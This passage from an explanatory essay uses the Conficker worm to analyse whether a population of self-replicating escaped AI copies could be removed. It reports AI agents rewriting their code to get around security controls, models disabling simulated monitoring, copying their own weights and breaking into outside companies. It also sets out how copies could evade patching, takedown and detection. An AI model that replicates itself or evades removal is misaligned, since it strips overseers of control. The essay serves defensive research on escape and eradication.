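Model size therefore gives defenders a large advantage against the largest models but a much smaller one against small models. A TV box running part of a model might get warm and respond slowly, but its owner would probably assume the box itself was at fault. Few people monitor such devices or install security software on them, so they could become as neglected as the PCs that stayed infected with Conficker for years. At the end of 2026, small models are easier to hide than large ones but worse at spreading, and that disadvantage shrinks as small models improve.

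### Whether a patch would still protect a machine

Conficker had only a few ways into a computer, and once an owner had closed them, it could not find others. The agents in Guan and colleagues' worm looked for whatever weaknesses each machine had, including reused passwords and bad settings. They could also look up flaws published after the model's training and use them within hours of disclosure.

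A worm that can use several flaws could infect many more machines than a worm that can use only one. Suppose that five flaws exist, that 30% of machines are unpatched against each (Qualys's January 2009 estimate for the flaw Conficker used), and that machines miss each patch independently. A worm that can use one flaw could infect 30% of machines, while one that can use all five could infect 83% (1 − 0.7^5). The true figure would be lower, because an owner who misses one patch tends to miss others, but it would still be well above 30%.

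In terms of the epidemic models, patching removes a machine from the susceptible group only until the worm finds another way in. A replicating AI would therefore fit the SIS model better than Conficker did. Guan and colleagues note that surviving copies can retake machines that defenders have cleaned.

Their worm, however, used only publicly known flaws and common mistakes, so a fully patched and carefully configured machine would have been safe from it. Defenders can also use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments and requiring a fresh login for every connection, which would limit the worm whichever flaw it used. They say even basic segmentation would have considerably hindered their prototype. These measures protect managed networks but do little for devices that nobody manages, such as a TV box.

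Adaptation could also make the copies harder to recognise. Antivirus software still identifies Conficker because its code stopped changing in 2009. In Guan and colleagues' trials, the agents several times rewrote their own code after a failure or to get around security controls, although nobody had told them to improve it. The weights might be easier to identify than the code, since a downloaded file has a known fingerprint. But many people install the same popular models deliberately, so finding one on a computer doesn't prove infection, and compressing the file differently changes its fingerprint.

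### Whether defenders could seize a command channel

The Working Group could cut off and count most of Conficker's bots because the bots checked predictable addresses for instructions. An AI agent carries its goal with it and plans its own next step. It doesn't need to contact anyone for orders, so defenders may have no equivalent address to take over.

Losing the ability to count the copies may matter more than losing control. Without a signal like the one Conficker's bots sent to the sinkholes, defenders could not tell whether ten copies remained or none, or know when they could stop looking.

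Copies that cooperate still have to communicate. The copies of Guan and colleagues' worm shared stolen passwords, agreed which machines each would attack and passed requests to the GPU machines. This traffic had recognisable patterns that monitoring software could be set to detect. CrowdStrike's operation against the Sality botnet in August 2026 suggests that defenders can sometimes manipulate such a network from inside. However, Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding its traffic, and a hostile designer would have no reason to impose that limit.

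A replicating AI would be easiest to remove if it depended on a commercial model. The essay *personality self replicators* points out that small text files, totalling around 50 kilobytes, define agents built on frameworks such as OpenClaw. Such an agent could instantly copy these files to another machine and keep using a model on a company's servers. Copying would be as easy as it was for Conficker, but the company could stop any copies it recognised by closing their accounts, whereas the Conficker Working Group had no equivalent way to stop the worm. The agent could get around this by moving to another provider or to a model it ran itself, though a different model might be less capable or refuse to continue.

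### Whether copies could come back

Old copies of Conficker survive on forgotten USB drives and in antivirus companies' collections, while copies of a downloadable AI model are on public sites in constant use. Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm could either carry its weights from machine to machine or download them again from a public site. Air and colleagues saw agents do both in their experiments. Most of the successful agents copied the files directly, but some fetched them from Hugging Face, a website where people share models, although nobody had suggested it.

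If a worm downloads its model weights from one website, the site can block the file or look for unusual downloads, but a worm that carries its weights does not depend on the site. Removing a popular model from the site would also not affect the copies that people had already downloaded, most of them for ordinary purposes.

Nobody could therefore eradicate an escaped open-weight model in the strict sense of leaving no stray copies. Defenders could still aim to remove every copy running as part of the worm. To restart the outbreak, somebody would then need the weights, the surrounding program that lets the model act, and either the original instructions or new ones.

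Defenders would have a better chance of eradicating a model whose developer has never released the weights. The only copies outside the company would be escaped or stolen ones, so there would be no public source to replace those that defenders deleted. A very large model would also be easier to find because few computers could run it. But a single copy on a disconnected disk could survive a worldwide cleanup, as Conficker has on USB drives, and it would be far more valuable to whoever found it than a copy of Conficker.

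### The race between copying and removal

A population shrinks only if defenders remove copies faster than the survivors replace them. Let *D* be the time in which the number of copies would double if nobody removed any, and let *H* be the removal half-life, the time in which half would disappear if no new ones appeared. While there are still plenty of vulnerable machines, the number of copies after a time *t* is

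copies(*t*) = copies(0) × 2^(*t*/*D* − *t*/*H*)

The number of copies falls only if the halving time from removal, *H*, is shorter than the doubling time from replication, *D*. If the doubling time were five days, for example, defenders would have to remove about 13% of all copies every day to keep the number steady.

The table shows what would happen to 10,000 copies at different removal rates. The times to extinction come from the formula by Brightwell and colleagues that allows for reinfection.

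| Removal half-life | Change in the number of copies | Expected time to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Halves every 1.25 days | 17 days |
| 2.5 days | Halves every 5 days | 66 days |
| 4 days | Halves every 20 days | 8 months |
| 5 days | Stays about the same | – |
| 10 days | Doubles every 10 days | Keeps growing |
| 539 days (77 weeks, as with Conficker) | Doubles every 5.05 days | Keeps growing |

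If the population of a replicating AI doubled every five days, one copy would become a million in about 100 days. Removing copies at Conficker's pace, with a half-life of 77 weeks, would delay that by one day.

But the two figures measure different things. The 77 weeks describe Conficker's net decline while it was still infecting new machines. The five days are an assumed doubling time for a population that does not yet exist, with nobody removing it. If owners cleaned 9% of infected machines a week, for example, and the worm replaced nearly all of those, removal alone would have halved the population in under eight weeks. That would still be about eleven times too slow to stop a population that doubled every five days.

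Conficker's 77 weeks also reflect how little effort people wanted to put into removing a worm without an operator. People have removed other malware much faster. After the FBI began sending Coreflood's stop command, contacts from American computers halved about every four days, though part of the fall was temporary. In the Dutch quarantine trial against Mirai, half of the quarantined customers were clean within 26 hours. Either rate would outpace an AI population that doubled every five days, but Coreflood had a command that defenders could use, and the provider in the Mirai trial already knew which customers were infected. Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, and the AI population would double twice in that time.

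The doubling time is just as uncertain. Guan and colleagues' worm spread from one machine to half of a 33-machine network in about five days, which is four doublings, or one about every 30 hours. Growth would probably be slower on real networks, which have fewer vulnerable machines and more defences. Conficker spread much faster on its first day. If a replicating AI does take days to double, defenders would have more time to respond at the start than they had when Conficker appeared in November 2008.

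Growth must also slow as vulnerable machines run out. In the SIS model, the infected share of those machines then settles at 1 − *D*/*H*, where *D* is the doubling time and *H* is the half-life of removal. If *D* is five days and *H* is ten, half of the vulnerable machines would be infected at any time. Defenders could end such an outbreak by protecting more than half of the vulnerable machines, even without removing copies any faster, provided the worm could not find another way in. They would have to do this in every network, though, because a single network where copying outpaced removal could keep reinfecting the others.

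## Arguments over whether an escaped AI population could be eradicated

Nobody has yet had to eradicate a population of escaped AI copies, and the people who have written about it disagree on whether anyone could. Some think it would be impossible once the copies were widespread. Others think it could work if defenders acted early and the owners of the relevant computers cooperated. One could also argue that eradication would be unnecessary, because defenders could suppress a weak remainder indefinitely, much as antivirus software does with Conficker.

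Writers disagree partly because they picture different kinds of AI. Some imagine a system more capable than any that exists, with copies in data centres around the world, while others imagine small models on neglected household devices. An argument that works for one of these often fails for the other.

### Why eradication might be impossible

The current worry that an escaped AI population could not be eradicated owes much to *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published in November 2024 for METR, a group that measures what AI models can do on their own. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws on it to describe an AI system that acquires computing power, copies its weights to new servers and adapts when people try to shut it down. Barnett lists 15 developments that could cause governments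 to lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates five of them, including the release of such a system, as "almost impossible" to reverse.

Barnett argues that even before any escape, a developer who deleted every copy of a model could not prove it to anyone else, and calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Developers save the weights repeatedly during training, which leaves many copies on different machines. The largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it afterwards takes only a few.

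This is a strong argument about stored copies, and the Conficker files on forgotten USB sticks fit it. It is weaker on running copies, which defenders would have to remove to end an outbreak. Barnett wants governments that distrust one another to be able to check that a dangerous model is gone, a much higher standard than stopping it from spreading. On running copies, Barnett says only that shutting down a dangerous replicating system could prove extraordinarily difficult, and cites research from RAND, an American policy institute, on how extreme countermeasures might fail.

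*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, gives an institutional reason for pessimism about eradication. Nobody has the authority to order a shutdown across the open internet. Stock exchanges can halt trading, software registries can withdraw a bad release, and national emergency teams coordinate responses to cyberattacks. But nobody has combined these powers across platforms, and a company that triggered a wide halt could not be sure the law would protect it.

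The Conficker Working Group also lacked an arrangement of this kind in 2009, and partly made up for it when most country-code domain registries agreed to help at short notice. The lack of an arrangement today is therefore weak evidence that people couldn't create one in an emergency. However, the registries only had to block domain names, and the group never managed anything comparable for cleaning infected machines.

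Reid and colleagues also point out that nobody can monitor the whole population of AI agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. Defenders would have to find runaway copies in a population like this, where most agents have a legitimate owner but few can prove it.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior national security officials after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. But the agents had already spread widely in the scenario, so this is evidence about responding late and unprepared. The participants asked for better tools to analyse AI attacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan to be in place before such a crisis.

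They also wanted very different responses depending on whether the attack came from China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If the copies doubled every five days, two weeks spent identifying the attacker would leave about seven times as many to remove.

### The most drastic options

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide. The paper, also from RAND, assumes an imminent catastrophe and an AI that can survive without people to maintain its machines. Vermeer examines three options and finds each unreliable, very costly or both.

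One way to eradicate an escaped AI population would be to destroy the computers it runs on with an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploded in space can create a pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground and damages the electronics attached to them. The field can reach 50,000 volts per metre, but a windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold, and data centres may be as well shielded. One explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 weapons, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. The pulses might also do more harm to the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI than to the AI itself.

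Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet. The large companies that carry most long-distance traffic could withdraw the routes that tell data where to go, but nearly all of them would have to act together, and many are outside the United States. A more practical target is the domain name system, which turns website names into numeric addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run its 13 root servers. But other servers keep copies of the data, so most lookups would probably work for about a day after the root servers were shut down, and an AI could use numeric addresses instead.

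Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel by satellite or through private networks. A shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its eradication without the internet.

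Neither Vermeer nor Barnett mentions Conficker, but its history supports Vermeer's point. The worm was found at the Gundremmingen nuclear plant on a network with no internet connection. Shutting down the internet would not have removed it, and would have made it harder to send patches and removal tools to infected machines elsewhere.

The earlier formulas give a rough idea of how long a shutdown would have to last. Suppose 10,000 AI copies are running, the shutdown stops all copying, and defenders can still remove half of the remaining copies every ten days. The last one would disappear after 141 days on average. If the internet came back after 30 days, 1,250 copies would still be running. With a doubling time of five days and the same rate of removal, they would be back to 10,000 in another month.

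Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into those machines and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, though they are still speculative. A hunter/killer's operators could give it whole data centres, a large advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal computing power one device at a time. But a hunter/killer restrained enough to stay under human control might lose to an AI without those restraints.

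Welchia, a worm meant to remove Blaster, was a crude version of the same idea. It caused problems of its own, though it was set to expire on a fixed date. Vermeer would ideally give digital vermin a kill switch, but warns that the rogue AI might find and exploit it. People might also interfere with the kill switch, as they did with WannaCry's.

Vermeer's findings are mainly a warning against relying on one improvised global measure, and they do not show that eradication is impossible in general. The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, but Vermeer expects these to work better where defenders can identify specific targets. Vermeer also suggests that countries could mount coordinated local and national responses if they planned together in advance. The findings have little bearing on a weak AI, because nobody would use a nuclear weapon to stop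 one.

### When eradication could work

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, comes closest to defending the view that people could regain control if they prepared and acted in time. The framework sorts incidents involving a hostile AI by how capable it is and how firmly it has established itself:

| Case | Capability | Established? | What defenders would face |
|---|---|---|---|
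| Nuisance rogue | Low | No | It resists shutdown but is not seriously hard to contain |
| Self-exfiltration window | High | Not yet | It still depends on computers and networks that they can identify |
| Replicating swarm | Low to moderate | Yes | Each copy is simple, but there are many and they adapt |
| Rogue AI | High | Yes | It has prepared for their countermeasures |

Gruetzemacher draws parallels from nuclear strategy, stock market halts and emergency reactor shutdowns. Conficker would be closest to the swarm case because it consisted of simple copies on a great many machines, although it could not adapt.

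These writers are not fully independent of one another. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, Vermeer helped write the report on the RAND exercise, and Barnett relies on Vermeer's work on the limits of extreme countermeasures. Their agreement that a late response would be very hard is therefore weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

The best chance of complete removal comes early, while the AI has few machines. If a single copy doubled every five days, there would be 64 copies after 30 days and about 4,000 after 60. Investigators could trace 64 machines one by one, as police do in ordinary hacking cases. With 4,000 machines in dozens of countries, they would depend on other people for most of the work.

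An AI's developers would often be the first people able to notice its escape. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that build them. In one part, a tester spent three weeks at Anthropic imagining he was an evil version of its model Claude and working out how to start an unauthorised copy without anyone catching him. Repeating such exercises could show whether a company would catch a real escape while only one copy existed.

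Eradication would also be easier if few machines could run the AI. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Governments could help keep it there by requiring AI chips to report their location and by steering small customers towards renting computing power instead of buying chips. But smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading AI chips to more places. Small models may not need these chips if Zhou and Freeman are right that such models could soon copy themselves across TV boxes.

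The machines' owners would also have to cooperate. Gruetzemacher's middle level of response includes shutting down groups of computers and cutting network connections. It assumes that the authorities can control the infrastructure the AI depends on, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that this assumption fails if the copies are on consumer devices. Cooperation can also fall short when removal is easy. In the PlugX cleanup, most of the countries that asked which of their addresses were infected never used the delete command.

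An AI that rented computers would be more vulnerable than one that hacked into them, because it would need money and the cloud company could close its account. Blocking its payments for computing would probably be easier than preventing every crime it might commit to earn the money. Neither measure would give defenders control over copies on hacked devices.

Defenders can also use AI to find vulnerabilities first, which would leave a replicating AI fewer ways into their networks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from release in April 2026, as capable of finding more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure.

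A patch for the flaw Conficker exploited existed before the worm did, so finding flaws was not what held up its removal. To speed up removal, AI would have to get fixes installed, including on machines whose owners were not paying attention, and the number of flaws it finds is no evidence that it can. More discoveries also mean more patches for owners to miss. Without a court's permission, software that repaired strangers' computers would conflict with the laws that Rodney Joffe of the Working Group complained about in 2009.

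Together, these conditions make eradication plausible for a large model that its developer never released, if somebody notices the escape within weeks and the copies are in data centres whose owners cooperate. Almost none of the conditions hold for a small public model on household devices.

### Whether defenders could live with a remainder

Incomplete eradication would matter less if the surviving copies could do little harm. Barnett accepts that some replicating systems might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale damage. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more ambitious idea from RAND of protecting critical infrastructure so well that even a superintelligent AI could not do serious harm. This would be difficult, but if it worked, even openly published models would no longer threaten human survival, and a few escaped copies would be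 tolerable.

Conficker is an example of a worm whose surviving infections people have tolerated. Nobody seems to have used the botnet again after its operators left, and registries and antivirus companies kept it contained with little effort.

Gruetzemacher accepts that an escaped AI may survive for a time, as long as it cannot operate freely. But if authorities lift the restrictions before removing it, it can operate freely again. Gruetzemacher considers permanent restrictions safe but extremely costly if they meant leaving networks and consumer devices disconnected. Suppression is therefore realistic only if ordinary security measures are enough, as they mostly were for Conficker.

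An AI might also prepare for this. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that governments are relaxing their restrictions, it reassembles the model and restarts it with instructions written in advance. Gruetzemacher concedes that running a model this way might be extremely slow and need too much computing power. Such an AI would still be worse than a copy of Conficker on an old USB stick, which can't run until someone plugs the stick in.

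If suppression lapsed, a very small surviving population would not take much longer to regrow than a larger one. At a doubling time of five days, 100 copies would become a million in 66 days and a single copy would take 100 days, so removing 99 of the last 100 copies would delay reaching a million by about a month.

The most serious objection to relying on suppression is that an escaped AI population could keep adapting, whereas Conficker stopped changing once its operators had gone. The worm could not find new flaws, disguise itself in new ways or choose new targets, so a defence that worked in 2010 still worked in 2020. Any surviving AIs could keep trying new approaches, and only one would need to succeed.

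A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose that each surviving copy has a chance *p* each week of finding a way to spread faster than defenders can remove it. The chance that at least one of *n* copies succeeds within *T* weeks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*)

The table assumes 1,000 surviving copies and a starting chance of one in a million per copy per week. That figure is invented, so only the differences between the rows matter.

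| What happens to *p* | Breakout within 5 years | Breakout within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 10% | 10% |
| Stays the same | 23% | 41% |
| Doubles every year | 80% | Nearly certain |

With 100 copies and a constant *p*, the ten-year figure falls from 41% to 5%. The number of remaining copies matters much more here than it does for regrowth after a lapse, because each copy is another chance for something to go wrong. The calculation probably overstates the danger in one respect, since it treats the copies as independent, and copies of the same AI model would tend to try the same things and fail in the same way.

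People who favour suppression can reply that *p* should fall. Defenders also have AI, with far more computing power behind it, and they keep patching flaws and replacing old machines. Other AI systems would compete for the same vulnerable devices. An escaped copy can collect notes and tools, but it is limited by the model it runs. It cannot easily make itself much more intelligent, because training a leading model takes thousands of GPUs, far more than the scattered surviving copies would have.

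That limit may not last. An escaped agent could replace its model with a better one whenever a company published one. Training also takes less computing power over time. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At those rates, a model that once took 10,000 GPUs to train would take ten after about two to six years, if the training time stayed the same. Whether *p* rises or falls therefore depends partly on what AI developers release, and the people responsible for suppressing the remainder would not control that.

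### What escaped models still could not do

How much harm any surviving copies could do, and how well they could resist removal, depends on what AI agents can do without help. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that current systems could not cause a serious loss of control. Agents failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In some laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated monitoring or copied what they had been told were their own weights to another server, but they usually failed in basic ways or the researchers caught them.

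Part of this assessment was already out of date when it appeared, because the report's chart of replication skills covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both released by early 2025.

Later evidence has narrowed several of the gaps. The identity checks matter less if an agent can break into machines instead of renting them, as leading models did in tests by Air and colleagues in May. In July, Common Dreams reported that an OpenAI model had broken into two outside companies on its own. Days later, Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by its own models during testing.

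The length of tasks that agents can complete is also growing faster. Bengio and colleagues gave a doubling time of seven months since 2019, while Air and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from METR of roughly four months. Over a year, task length would grow about threefold at the first rate and eightfold at the second.

As of late 2026, no small model had spread by itself, and no AI had kept a population of copies alive for long while people were trying to remove it. Air and colleagues say current systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate, though they expect training for long, independent tasks to encourage one. They think even attackers with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents.

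### What would settle the disagreement

People who think eradication is impossible and people who think it is feasible differ mainly on how early anyone would notice an escape and which machines the copies could use. Whether suppression would be enough depends more on how the surviving copies change over time. Researchers could test most of these questions on closed networks before any real escape:

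| Question | Result that would favour the defenders | Result that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Would anyone notice in time? | AI companies catch nearly every tester who tries to start a hidden copy | An unauthorised copy runs for months before anyone finds it |
| Could the copies live on ordinary devices? | Small models keep failing on real devices that require a login | A small model completes several generations of copying without help |
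| Could removal outpace copying? | Defenders clear a network faster than the copies retake it | Copies retake cleaned and patched machines through other flaws |
| Would a remainder improve? | Copies left alone for a year spread no better than at the start | They switch to better models or find ways past new defences |
| Could anyone confirm that it was gone? | Searchers find every copy that testers have hidden | They declare a network clean while copies are still running |

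Testing whether the copies could improve would be hardest, because they would need enough time, computing power and access to new models to have a fair chance. They would lack much of this on a closed network, so their failure to improve there would be weak evidence that they would fail on the open internet.

The last question would be easier to test, and everyone in the debate needs an answer to it. Without something like Conficker's sinkhole logs, defenders could remove the last copy, not know it, and keep searching for years.
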